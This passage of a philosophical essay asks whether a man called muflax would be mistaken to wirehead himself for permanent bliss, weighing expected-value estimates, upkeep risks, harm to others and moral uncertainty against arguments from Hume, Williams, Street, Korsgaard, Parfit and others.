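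A more serious doubt is whether the bliss would stay at 10. People tend to drift back to their usual level of happiness after good and bad events, which *Wireheading Done Right* treats as a serious problem. Suppose the present electrode gives 10 a year for ten years and then only the ordinary 5. Wireheading now would be worth 100 + 150 = 250. Waiting ten years and then using the same electrode would be worth 50 + 100 + 100, also 250, so muflax would lose nothing by waiting, and any chance of a better method would make waiting worthwhile. In an essay on wireheading as a danger to civilisation, Alexey Turchin and a coauthor think electrical stimulation would avoid the tolerance that drugs produce because it acts on neurons directly. If they are right, muflax again needs a one-in-three chance of a better method to justify waiting.

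Whatever the numbers, this argument only justifies delay, because muflax has no reason left to wait once the best method he can hope for has arrived.

### Who looks after the wirehead?

According to Turchin and his coauthor, Olds and Milner never measured whether rats with electrodes would press the lever until they starved, as people often say, because they killed their rats to examine the brains. In a later experiment the rats did starve themselves, but the experimenters recorded only the weight loss because they needed the animals alive. When monkeys had unlimited access to drugs, most of those on cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, some of overdoses and at least one probably of starvation. But three of the five on another stimulant, diethylpropion, survived the month-long experiment.

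A wirehead wouldn't inevitably starve, but somebody would have to feed him. The operation is also risky, since even the best deep brain stimulation carries a 3% chance of bleeding in the brain and a 3–5% chance of an infection that requires a second operation. Electrodes deteriorate, and increasing the current may eventually kill neurons.

For someone who cares about pleasure, a single risk of this size is not very important. If there were a 3% chance that the operation would kill him, the expected value of wireheading would fall from 400 to 388, and forty ordinary years are worth only 200. A risk that recurs every year matters much more. Suppose that after the first year there is a 4% chance each year that the device, the carers or the money will fail and that he will die as a result. The expected total is then

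10 × (1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … + 0.96³⁹) ≈ 201,

so he gains almost nothing by wireheading. With a yearly risk of 1%, the total is about 331, still well above 200.

muflax couldn't do much to reduce this risk once he was wireheaded. If his carers fed him badly or stole his savings, he would feel as happy as before until his body gave out. One commenter in his thread based an objection on this kind of helplessness. People enjoy being knowledgeable, charming and strong, he argued, because these things give them the power to get what they want. A thorough procedure would make a wirehead delight in powers he didn't have. The commenter granted that the semblance of pleasure is pleasure, but said that the semblance of power is not power.

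He is right, but muflax might want power only as a means to pleasure. If so, muflax can do without power as long as his supply of pleasure is safe. Nozick told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. In a later version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. denisbider gave the job to a benevolent AI. He thinks pleasure is a trap only because people have to keep mastering their environment, and the AI would do that for them.

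So the need for upkeep is an objection to wireheading without reliable carers, much as Yvain's warning was an objection to badly placed electrodes. It may be decisive for anyone now alive, because nobody can promise forty years of faultless care to a person who won't notice if the care stops. But someone who was guaranteed that care would need a different reason to refuse.

### What other people lose

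Lincoln Cannon's *whats wrong with being wirehead* (2013) predicts that a wirehead will quickly neglect his friends and family and lose their trust, and that he will care less about this than about being a wirehead. If so, his friends and family bear most of the loss. A commenter in muflax's thread similarly complained that a wirehead only makes the world worse, by using up resources without creating anything for anyone else.

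muflax has to care about this only if other people's pleasure counts for him, and caring about how he feels himself doesn't commit him to that. It is harder to avoid for someone who defends wireheading with Hewitt Rawlette's or Sinhababu's arguments, since both count everyone's pleasure.

Suppose muflax would gain 5 units a year by wireheading, while his family and friends would lose 8 between them because they would miss him and pay for his care. If he counts each of their units as w of his own, he should not wirehead when w is above 5/8. That rules out wireheading for an impartial hedonist (w = 1) but not for a complete egoist (w = 0), who would go ahead.

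Even if nobody would miss a recluse who has enough savings to pay for his own care, some views could still object to his wireheading, because he could spend the money on strangers instead. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example in which every $100 given to a malaria charity provides one extra year of healthy life. At that price, giving $1,000 a year would provide ten such years each time, worth 50 units of pleasure if each is like an ordinary year, while wireheading would give him only 5 more units.

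This objection disappears if everyone wireheads, since nobody is left outside to miss anyone or to need help. The commenter who complained about wasted resources admitted he might not object to wireheading everyone forever, if that were sustainable. But an impartial hedonist would still have a reason not to go first. Each person he helped into secure bliss would add 5 units a year, as much as he would gain by going in himself. If he could help two people a year, he should put off his own operation until nobody was left to help.

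He would also have to account for the people who don't want to wirehead. As long as muflax's friends refuse, they will miss him, and being able to wirehead too doesn't make them any happier. And if a generation of wireheads had no children, the pleasure would end when they died, so a hedonist who counts future people has to make sure there are some. Turchin and his coauthor think stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but they list falling fertility among the ways it could contribute to a collapse.

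### Losing control

One of muflax's critics thought that people disagree about wireheading because they expect it to affect their self-control differently. He proposed that the brain has at least two decision systems. One steers towards safe, immediate rewards, and the other plans ahead and pursues more complicated aims in the outside world. Under stress or temptation, the first can override the second. The planning system predicts this and tries to avoid situations where it could happen. The critic guessed that, perhaps in everyone, the planning system ranks keeping some control above any amount of pleasure. It can misjudge the risk of losing control, though, as it does in addicts who are sure they can stop whenever they like, and people might mind wireheading less if it sounded more like a computer game than like heroin.

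muflax asked him why he sided with the planning system. "I am not siding with it, I am it," he answered. muflax, who didn't mind losing control, associated this attitude with his Buddhist background and doubted that his conscious mind played much part in his decisions anyway.

If muflax was right about himself, not everyone puts control first. The theory may still explain why many people recoil from wireheading, but muflax could accept that explanation and remain just as willing to do it.

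A better argument is that control is useful even to someone who doesn't value it for its own sake. Wireheading today is worth 400 units if nobody can change the wire once it is in, and 400 + 150p if somebody can upgrade it. At p = 1/3 the difference is 50 units, so muflax should be willing to give up to five years of bliss to keep the upgrade possible.

muflax doesn't have to control the wire himself, and it may be safer if he doesn't. The American woman with the electrode in her thalamus sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. muflax could appoint a trustee to maintain and upgrade the wire, and tell the trustee to ignore anything he said afterwards. For someone who cares only about pleasure, losing control is a reason to choose the trustee carefully.

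Other commenters went further and said that wireheading is a kind of death. One saw little difference between being wireheaded and being shot in the head while somebody built a blissful creature in his place, because he would no longer care about anything he cared about before. Unlike the argument about control, this one should worry an egoist. If muflax wants the bliss for himself, the wirehead has to be him. If the probability that it wouldn't be him is s, and a stranger's bliss is worth nothing to him, then wireheading is worth 400(1 − s), and he should refuse if s is above 1/2. He could reply that he also stops caring about his ordinary concerns in deep meditation, yet he doesn't cease to exist. An impartial hedonist doesn't need a reply, since he doesn't mind whose bliss it is.

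### If something besides pleasure might matter

muflax was suspending judgment, so he presumably gave his critics some chance of being right. Let q be the probability he gives to the view that worldly good counts equally with pleasure, unit for unit. An ordinary year has 5 units of pleasure and 6 of worldly good, so its expected value is 5 + 6q. A wireheaded year is worth 10 on either view. Ordinary life therefore wins only if 5 + 6q is more than 10, which means that q must be above 5/6, or about 83%. (The weights in earlier examples divided a fixed total between the two goods. Here pleasure keeps its full value and the worldly good, if it counts, comes on top.)

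The threshold is this high because he would lose five times as much by wrongly refusing as by wrongly accepting. If worldly good counts, the ordinary year is worth 11 and the wireheaded year 10. If it doesn't, the ordinary year is worth only 5 and the wireheaded year is still worth 10.

Pointing out how many things might matter doesn't help much. If friendship, knowledge, freedom and achievement each have a 30% chance of mattering, as assumed earlier, at least one of them probably does. But if the 6 units are divided evenly among them, their combined expected value is still only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the ordinary year is worth 6.8.

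An objector could instead suppose that worldly good matters much more than pleasure. If it might count for five times as much, muflax should refuse when q is above 1/6. If it might count for a thousand times as much, a q of 1/1,200 is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the general problem that a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes can dominate a person's deliberations. Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities, and others would put a ceiling on value, but both proposals have odd consequences. muflax could also use the same argument for bliss, by supposing a small chance that perfect bliss is a million times better than anyone imagines.

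### Waiting to find out

The comparison so far has been between permanent bliss and permanent ordinary life. But muflax can still wirehead after a decade of ordinary life, whereas he may not be able to return to ordinary life after a decade of wireheading. Suppose he learns while he waits whether worldly good counts, and then wireheads only if it doesn't. The table gives the value of each plan over forty years, and the credence at which it beats the 400 he would get by wireheading now.

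| Plan | Expected value | Better than wireheading now if |
|---|---|---|
| Never wirehead | 200 + 240q | q is above 5/6 (83%) |
| Wait ten years and find out | 350 + 90q | q is above 5/9 (56%) |
| Wait one year and find out | 395 + 45q | q is above 1/9 (11%) |
| Wait ten years with a 10% chance of finding out | 350 + 63q | q is above 50/63 (79%) |

In the last row, he wireheads after ten years unless he has learned that worldly good counts.

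MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same method to a student called Sophie. She can save a hundred strangers' lives by working for a charity, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. On these figures she should become a lawyer. But if she could learn the truth for certain by studying ethics, it would be worth studying for a little over sixteen of her forty working years.

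Nobody can offer Sophie or muflax that certainty. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether pleasure is the only good, and muflax may be no closer to an answer in another ten years. As the OECD says of forests, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. The last row of the table, where waiting has only a one-in-ten chance of giving him the answer, is probably closer to his position than the second row is.

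The case for waiting also assumes that wireheading is irreversible. Suppose doctors could wake a wirehead after ten years, with his judgment unharmed, and tell him what philosophers had found. He would get 10 a year in the meantime and then make an informed choice, for a total of 400 + 30q. This would be better than waiting outside unless q was above 5/6. So uncertainty about what matters gives him no reason to put off reversible wireheading unless he was already confident enough to refuse it.

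### Can anyone compare the two theories?

The formula 5 + 6q assumes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same whether or not anything else is good. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends this assumption for an imaginary woman, Clara, who is sure that pleasure counts and unsure whether beauty does. Both theories she takes seriously agree about pleasure, so Tarsney thinks she can use it as the common unit. To find an option's expected value, she then multiplies its beauty by the chance that beauty counts and adds its pleasure, which is the same calculation as muflax's.

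Tarsney admits that this doesn't always work. Clara might believe that if hedonism is true, pleasure has value independent of anyone's attitudes, but that if it is false, morality is just the pursuit of whatever people happen to value. She would then have no obvious reason to think that a unit of pleasure is worth the same in both cases. muflax could easily be in this position, since his case for pleasure might rest on Hewitt Rawlette's claim that we can feel its goodness, while his doubts might rest on the idea that people simply value different things.

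MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Tarsney's defence begs the question even in the favourable case. They imagine someone who takes three theories seriously. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each unit keeps its value from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney would say that this person is irrational unless he can explain why pleasure counts for more on one theory than on another. They reply that a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about such comparisons. They prefer to suppose that every theory places its options on a single scale of value, much as rival physical theories can disagree about an object's mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't obvious that rival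 theories share a scale.

muflax's answer depends on this. Suppose that if worldly good counts, each unit of either good is worth only half as much as a unit of pleasure would be if pleasure were the only good. The ordinary year then wins by 5.5 to 5 instead of 11 to 10, and he needs a q above 10/11, or 91%, to refuse. If each unit is worth twice as much, the ordinary year wins by 22 to 20 and 5/7, or 71%, is enough. Neither supposition changes which life is better on either theory.

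Some philosophers think he shouldn't make the comparison. Elizabeth Harman and others hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on how confident he is in them, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know which are true. Under another rule, My Favourite Theory, he would act on whichever theory he finds most probable. If he were 60% confident that worldly good counts, he would refuse the electrode, whereas under the expected-value formula he would choose it over never wireheading, by 10 to 8.6. Johan Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, but in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* he argues that a person who follows it can make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series, according to every theory he gives any credence to. He argues that other rules that avoid comparing theories have the same problem.

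If muflax does compare them, and waiting ten years would settle the question, then at 60% he should wait. Waiting would give him 350 + 90 × 0.6 = 404 units, only 4 more than wireheading today.

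## Is there an argument that binds him whatever he values?

muflax could escape every objection that starts from what he accepts by caring only about his own pleasure and having a safe, permanent supply of it. An opponent who still wants to say that he would be making a mistake needs an argument that gives him a reason to refuse whatever he cares about. Several philosophers doubt that there can be one.

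### Reasons and what a person already wants

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the best-known statement of doubt that such an argument exists. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only in a loose sense, because it rests on a false belief or because the person has chosen means that won't get him what he wants. On his view, once someone has corrected both errors, reasoning can't show that he wants the wrong thing.

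Hume added that it isn't contrary to reason either to prefer a smaller good to a greater one while admitting that it is smaller. On his view, then, an opponent of wireheading can't call muflax unreasonable for taking the electrode, and a hedonist can't call Phoebe, Carlsmith's physicist, unreasonable for turning down a life that she agrees would feel better.

In the late 1970s, Bernard Williams defended a more flexible version. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach a motive for doing it by deliberating soundly from what he already cares about. This means a person can be wrong about his own reasons. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle he thinks contains gin contains petrol. Williams says he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because he would lose the motive if he knew the facts.

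Williams's other example comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if nothing Wingrave cares about could lead him to enlist through sound deliberation, the family's claim is false or a misleading way of saying something else, though they can still call him a disappointment.

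If Williams is right, muflax's opponents are in the same position as Wingrave's family unless they can find a motive in muflax to appeal to. He may have more such motives than he thinks, because Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation. If picturing his friends' grief in detail would make muflax want to spare them, he may already have an unnoticed reason to refuse wireheading. But this argument also starts from what he values, and it doesn't work on someone who pictures the grief and still doesn't mind.

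### Minds that no argument reaches

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how minds work. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he claims that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind rejects it. His example is a mind that accepts an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a tiny grey man under that transistor, who climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3. This second mind would reject the argument, and nothing in the argument could prevent that. He also thinks we can't appeal to a perfectly open mind that starts without assumptions, because removing all of a mind's assumptions would leave something like a rock.

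This seems right, but it doesn't show that there is no truth about wireheading. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* responds to people who cite Yudkowsky's claim as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The same claim holds for arithmetic, yet hardly anyone concludes that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. By a standard rule, the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. A mind that started with different assumptions about the barrel could reason just as consistently and get 2/7, but its assumptions wouldn't change what is in the barrel.

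One reader thought that, at least in mathematics, some arguments would again be universally compelling if we considered only minds that can function. A mind that doesn't want to die, but concludes that it should drink something because it knows it is poisonous, won't survive long. The reader suggested that a functioning mind is one that gets what it desires more often than it would by not desiring it. But muflax fits that definition, because he wants bliss and wireheading would give it to him.

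Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, applies the doubt to values. In a 2009 paper she describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who hold bizarre values without any inconsistency or factual mistake. One is a Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Street thinks a person's reasons depend on the values he happens to start with, so this Caligula would have reason to torture people. If she accepts that, she should readily accept that a consistent muflax has reason to wirehead.

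Street has since looked for a more universal argument, and in papers from 2016 she suggests that every agent faces the problem of becoming attached to things that can be lost. Her solution, drawn from Buddhism, is to identify with pure awareness instead of with any particular person's point of view, which she thinks leads to an ethics of compassion. muflax, who had a Buddhist background and thought of wireheading as liberation from suffering, might well be interested. But a wirehead with a guaranteed supply of bliss has also stopped worrying about loss. Street's argument would count against wireheading only if she could show that compassion is a better solution, and muflax could ask what makes it better.

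Someone might still argue successfully against wireheading, but they would have to either find something muflax can't avoid accepting or defend a truth about value that he may never accept.

### Is the bliss counterfeit?

One candidate argument starts from what reward is for. Pleasure normally signals that something good has happened, such as a meal or a reunion with a friend. A wirehead produces the signal without the good thing, as a forger prints a banknote with nothing behind it. On this argument, his bliss is counterfeit and worthless even if he likes it.

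A LessWrong contributor used this idea to define wireheading in 2012. People can't easily work out how well their lives are going by their own standards, so they rely on substitutes that are easier to measure, such as how happy they feel. On this definition, someone is wireheaded if he systematically exploits a gap between the substitute and how well his life is going by his own standards.

A reader illustrated the gap with Stan the Family Man, who loves his family but wrongly believes that he cares about their safety only because it makes him happy. A mad scientist offers either to kill the family and make Stan think they are alive, or to give them a billion dollars and make Stan think they are dead. Stan chooses to have them killed and feels happy, but he has lost what he really wanted.

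The definition gives the right answer about Stan. But if someone's real aim is pleasure, his pleasure isn't a stand-in for something else he wants, so the definition doesn't count him as wireheaded. Another reader objected that a man could then put a wire in his brain to give himself intense pleasure and still not be a wirehead. We could call muflax's bliss counterfeit only if we already knew that it ought to stand for something else.

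Natural selection favoured pleasures that led to more descendants. If that makes wireheading a counterfeit pleasure, then diet soda is counterfeit too. One commenter had read that a man could hire a surrogate mother in India to bear his child for $10,000, and asked why he wasn't spending all his money on this. Only someone who thinks it matters what his pleasures evolved for has to take that question seriously.

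An opponent could say instead that pleasure is supposed to signal what is good for the person himself. David Pearce has a good reply. People with nerve damage can feel severe pain in a foot that has nothing wrong with it. The pain is a false alarm, but it is just as bad as pain from a broken bone. Pearce asks why bliss that signals nothing should be any less good, if pain can be fully bad without signalling anything.

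The argument from function fails on its own because people want pleasure for its own sake. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is useless only because nobody wants the reading for its own sake. Someone might answer that pleasure differs from pain, since we don't doubt that nerve pain is bad but may doubt that a man's happiness is worth much if it rests on his false belief that his wife loves him. But his case bothers us because his wife doesn't love him, not because his brain has sent an inaccurate signal. The argument can be rescued only by adding that pleasure is worthless without a real good behind it, which is close to what the opponent of wireheading set out to prove.

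### Does acting commit him to staying an agent?

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, starts from the fact that muflax makes choices, which he can't easily deny. She holds that some standards come from what a thing is. A house has to give shelter, so a builder who leaves off the roof has failed by the standards of building houses. She thinks acting has such standards too, and that anyone who acts must at least be trying to take effective means to his ends and to follow principles that could hold for everyone.

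She also argues that when we choose an end, we treat it as worth pursuing. She thinks its worth comes from our choosing it, so we must also value our capacity for rational choice, which she calls our humanity. The argument would apply even to Street's Caligula, because everyone who values anything makes choices.

Korsgaard uses the argument against people who see no reason to be moral, but an opponent could extend it to wireheading as follows.

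1. muflax chooses bliss and so treats it as worth having.
2. Its worth comes from his capacity to choose rationally, so he must value that capacity.
3. Permanent wireheading would destroy the capacity.
4. So he can't consistently choose permanent wireheading.

Critics reject the second step because something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. muflax needs oxygen to value anything, but he needn't regard oxygen as good for its own sake. Even if he has to value his capacity for choice, it doesn't follow that he must value it more than any amount of bliss.

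A stricter Kantian could say that nothing else can outweigh the worth of rational agency. Kant condemned suicide to escape misery because he thought the person treats himself as a mere means to a tolerable condition. But this reasoning also seems to condemn a dying patient in agony who asks his doctors to keep him unconscious until the end. Anyone who thinks this request is reasonable already accepts that a person may sometimes give up his agency because of how he would otherwise feel.

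In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects to this whole strategy. You have a reason to follow the rules of chess only if you have a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines someone who says the same about agency. If acting requires certain aims, he is content to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks those aims. Korsgaard can refuse to call what he does "action", but she hasn't given him a reason to care whether it is.

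Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that nobody can step outside agency to think about whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is part of being one. A chess player, by contrast, can leave the board to think about whether chess is worth playing. So if the shmagent is really arguing with us, he is already exercising the agency he says he doesn't care about.

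This is a strong reply to the shmagent, but it doesn't help against muflax, who doesn't claim to stand outside agency but wants to know whether he has a good reason to leave it. Ferrero says explicitly that an agent can choose to leave, for example by going to sleep or committing suicide. The agent has to respect the standards of agency while making and carrying out that decision, but they don't require him to remain an agent afterwards.

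In a footnote, Ferrero even allows that a person could stop being an agent without dying. The person might turn into a "weather-watcher", Galen Strawson's name for an imaginary creature that has feelings about the weather but can't do anything. Ferrero grants that some agents might find such a life attractive and try to bring it about. A permanent wirehead would be much like a weather-watcher who always enjoys the weather.

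Later defenders of the strategy don't close this gap. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, by Hille Paakkunainen, argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. That may be enough to answer Enoch. But if there is no such reason, muflax's opponents can't use this argument to persuade him to remain an agent. Even if Korsgaard is right that every agent has to follow certain standards, muflax could follow all of them until the surgeon switches on the current. The argument against wireheading needs the further premise that agency is worth preserving whatever he has to give up for it.

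### Is wireheading a kind of death?

The critics who called wireheading a kind of death might mean that muflax would survive and feel the bliss himself, but would stop choosing, planning and caring about anything beyond his own feelings. It would then be natural to say that the agent had died, although the body and perhaps the person lived on.

We still need a reason why this death would be bad for him. A common view is that ordinary death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would have had. A man who dies today instead of living forty more years at 5 units of pleasure a year loses 200 units. But a wirehead gets twice as much pleasure, so wireheading could only deprive him of goods other than pleasure, and muflax doubts that there are any.

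Calling wireheading death doesn't give muflax a new reason to refuse it. It may well make him recoil, because people have strong feelings about death, but those feelings developed when dying never came with forty years of bliss. A critic who would hate to go on existing without his projects can reasonably say that wireheading would be as bad as death for him. To agree, muflax would have to care about his own projects in the same way.

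### Is contact with reality good for everyone?

The remaining option is to argue that contact with reality is good for a person whether or not he wants it. If this is true, muflax would lose something by wireheading even if he never missed it. This argument has the right form because it doesn't depend on his values, but he will ask why he should believe the premise.

In another essay, Carlsmith tries to make the value of reality vivid by describing a machine that leaves its user alone and mistaken. One man in it loves a partner who is the simulated equivalent of a cardboard cutout, and the machine interferes with his judgment so that he doesn't notice. A mathematician in the same kind of machine believes she is proving one theorem after another, but her proofs are gibberish. A holy woman has ecstatic visions of God, which the machine makes by shuffling images from her memory. Carlsmith expects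 both women would want to leave if they learned the truth, even if it meant somewhat less pleasure.

The examples are moving, but they are about people who fail at what they were trying to do. The holy woman wants to meet the real God, and she would be horrified to find she had been worshipping scraps of her own memory. muflax's wirehead isn't trying to meet God or prove theorems. He is more like the user of another machine Carlsmith mentions, who lies alone on a beach in total bliss and isn't deceived about his relationships. It is less obvious that anything has gone wrong for him.

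Carlsmith defends caring about reality as a legitimate option that nobody is obliged to take. If you want to know what happened in ancient Rome, and someone offers you a button that would make you believe a more entertaining false history, you can decline because you want to know about Rome. You don't have to show that declining makes your life go better. Carlsmith has a friend who would enter an experience machine if the world's problems were solved. Carlsmith would miss him but be glad for him to have the chance.

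He also wonders how much contact with reality anybody has. A person who knows there is milk in the fridge has only a few images and predictions in mind, and the milk is a strange quantum object that he barely understands. One reader remarked that people can't see all the colours that pigeons see. If contact just means having accurate beliefs, a wirehead might have it, because he could know he is sitting in a chair with a wire in his head and hold very few other beliefs, all of them true. An opponent would have to explain how much contact a good life needs, and why nothing can make up for having less of it.

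Someone could use muflax's own question to argue against him. He wanted to know whether wireheading was really bad, and a comforting falsehood wouldn't have satisfied him, so he apparently values the truth. But he may want it only to help him choose well, just as people who ask for directions to the beach want accurate ones but stop caring about them once they arrive.

Most people's intuitions favour reality, but surveys of those intuitions are only weak evidence that reality is valuable. An opponent who wants firmer support might try to show that wants can be mistaken even when they are consistent. If so, muflax's wants could be mistaken despite their consistency.

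### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagined a man who seems irrational even though he has made no factual mistake and his wants don't contradict each other. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

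Street's 2009 paper defends him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, sets out her two interpretations of the case and proposes a third.

| Version | What happens on Tuesday | Is he irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| His wants change at midnight | He hates the pain and tries to undo what his earlier self arranged | Unclear, because he is almost two people at war |
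| He is always indifferent to Tuesday pain | He feels detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals | Apparently not, because he doesn't really suffer |
| He cares about the label "Tuesday" | The pain would be agonising if he thought it was Wednesday | Chappell says yes |

In the second version, the man could wake up in a dungeon with no calendar, notice that pain no longer bothered him, and conclude that it was Tuesday. Chappell objects that this man only prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is sensible. To test the original idea, Chappell has the man choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, in a machine that convinces him it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks the intense suffering, he looks as irrational as he did in Parfit's original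 case.

Chappell's version is convincing, but he says that its verdict rests on intuition. Someone who shares Hume's view can reply that the man merely has a very strange preference, as a commenter did in a later online debate. The case therefore supports objective value only with an intuition, although many more people share this intuition than the one about reality.

Even if Parfit is right that some consistent wants are mistaken, we still need to know which ones. The Tuesday man ignores agony that he will certainly feel, and he can't point to any difference between Tuesday's agony and Wednesday's that would justify this. muflax isn't ignoring any feeling. He can also explain why he treats pleasure differently from contact with reality. Pleasure feels good, and contact with reality often doesn't feel like anything. The essay that started the online debate even used Parfit's case to argue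 that a sufficiently rational being would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing, a conclusion muflax would accept.

Better reasoning is also unlikely to settle the matter. A participant in the debate compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves a person along the threads towards greater coherence, but nothing marks the true centre, so someone who starts in the wrong part of the web may never get there. The essayist disagreed, and thought that reasoning lets people grasp new truths as well as make their old beliefs more coherent.

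If the participant is right, someone who believes in objective value can consistently say that muflax is wrong while admitting that no argument would convince him. Korsgaard complains that realists of this sort merely assert the standard that the sceptic is asking them to justify. They can reply that a claim can be true whether or not the sceptic accepts it, just as the contents of the barrel don't depend on what anyone believes about them. But we can open a barrel and count the balls. There is no agreed way to check whether reality is good for someone who doesn't want it, so the argument succeeds only if we already accept a premise that muflax has been given no independent reason to believe.

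### Disagreement doesn't license force

Even if someone proved that contact with reality is good for everyone, they would need a further argument to justify pulling the wire out of muflax's head. The commenter rwallace made this point in the discussion of Sotala's *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*. If Wei Dai chose to wirehead, rwallace might think he was missing much of what life has to offer, but that wouldn't give rwallace the right to unwirehead him by force. Wei Dai would have no more right to wirehead rwallace.

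The distinction applies to both sides. denisbider's benevolent AI would need a justification for changing people's preferences even if hedonism were true. An opponent who thinks muflax is throwing his life away can argue with him, refuse to pay for the operation and tell him how much his friends will miss him. The arguments about function, agency and reality don't establish whether the opponent may also use force, such as locking him up.

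rwallace, who insisted on informed consent before any rewiring, made an exception for people with extreme mental disabilities, who can't consent to anything. In their case he thought it would be right to repair the disability first, if the technology existed, and then ask them. This causes a difficulty for permanent wireheading. If the procedure leaves muflax unable to weigh reasons, he too can no longer give or refuse consent, and the exception seems to allow a surgeon to restore him so that he can be asked. To prevent that, muflax would have to say in advance whether anyone may wake him.

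The rule against force doesn't bind everyone regardless of their values, either. rwallace called it a moral axiom, and Street's Caligula would reject it. But muflax and his critics can both accept it without agreeing about pleasure. If they do, muflax can decide about the electrode for himself, and his critics can keep telling him he is wrong.
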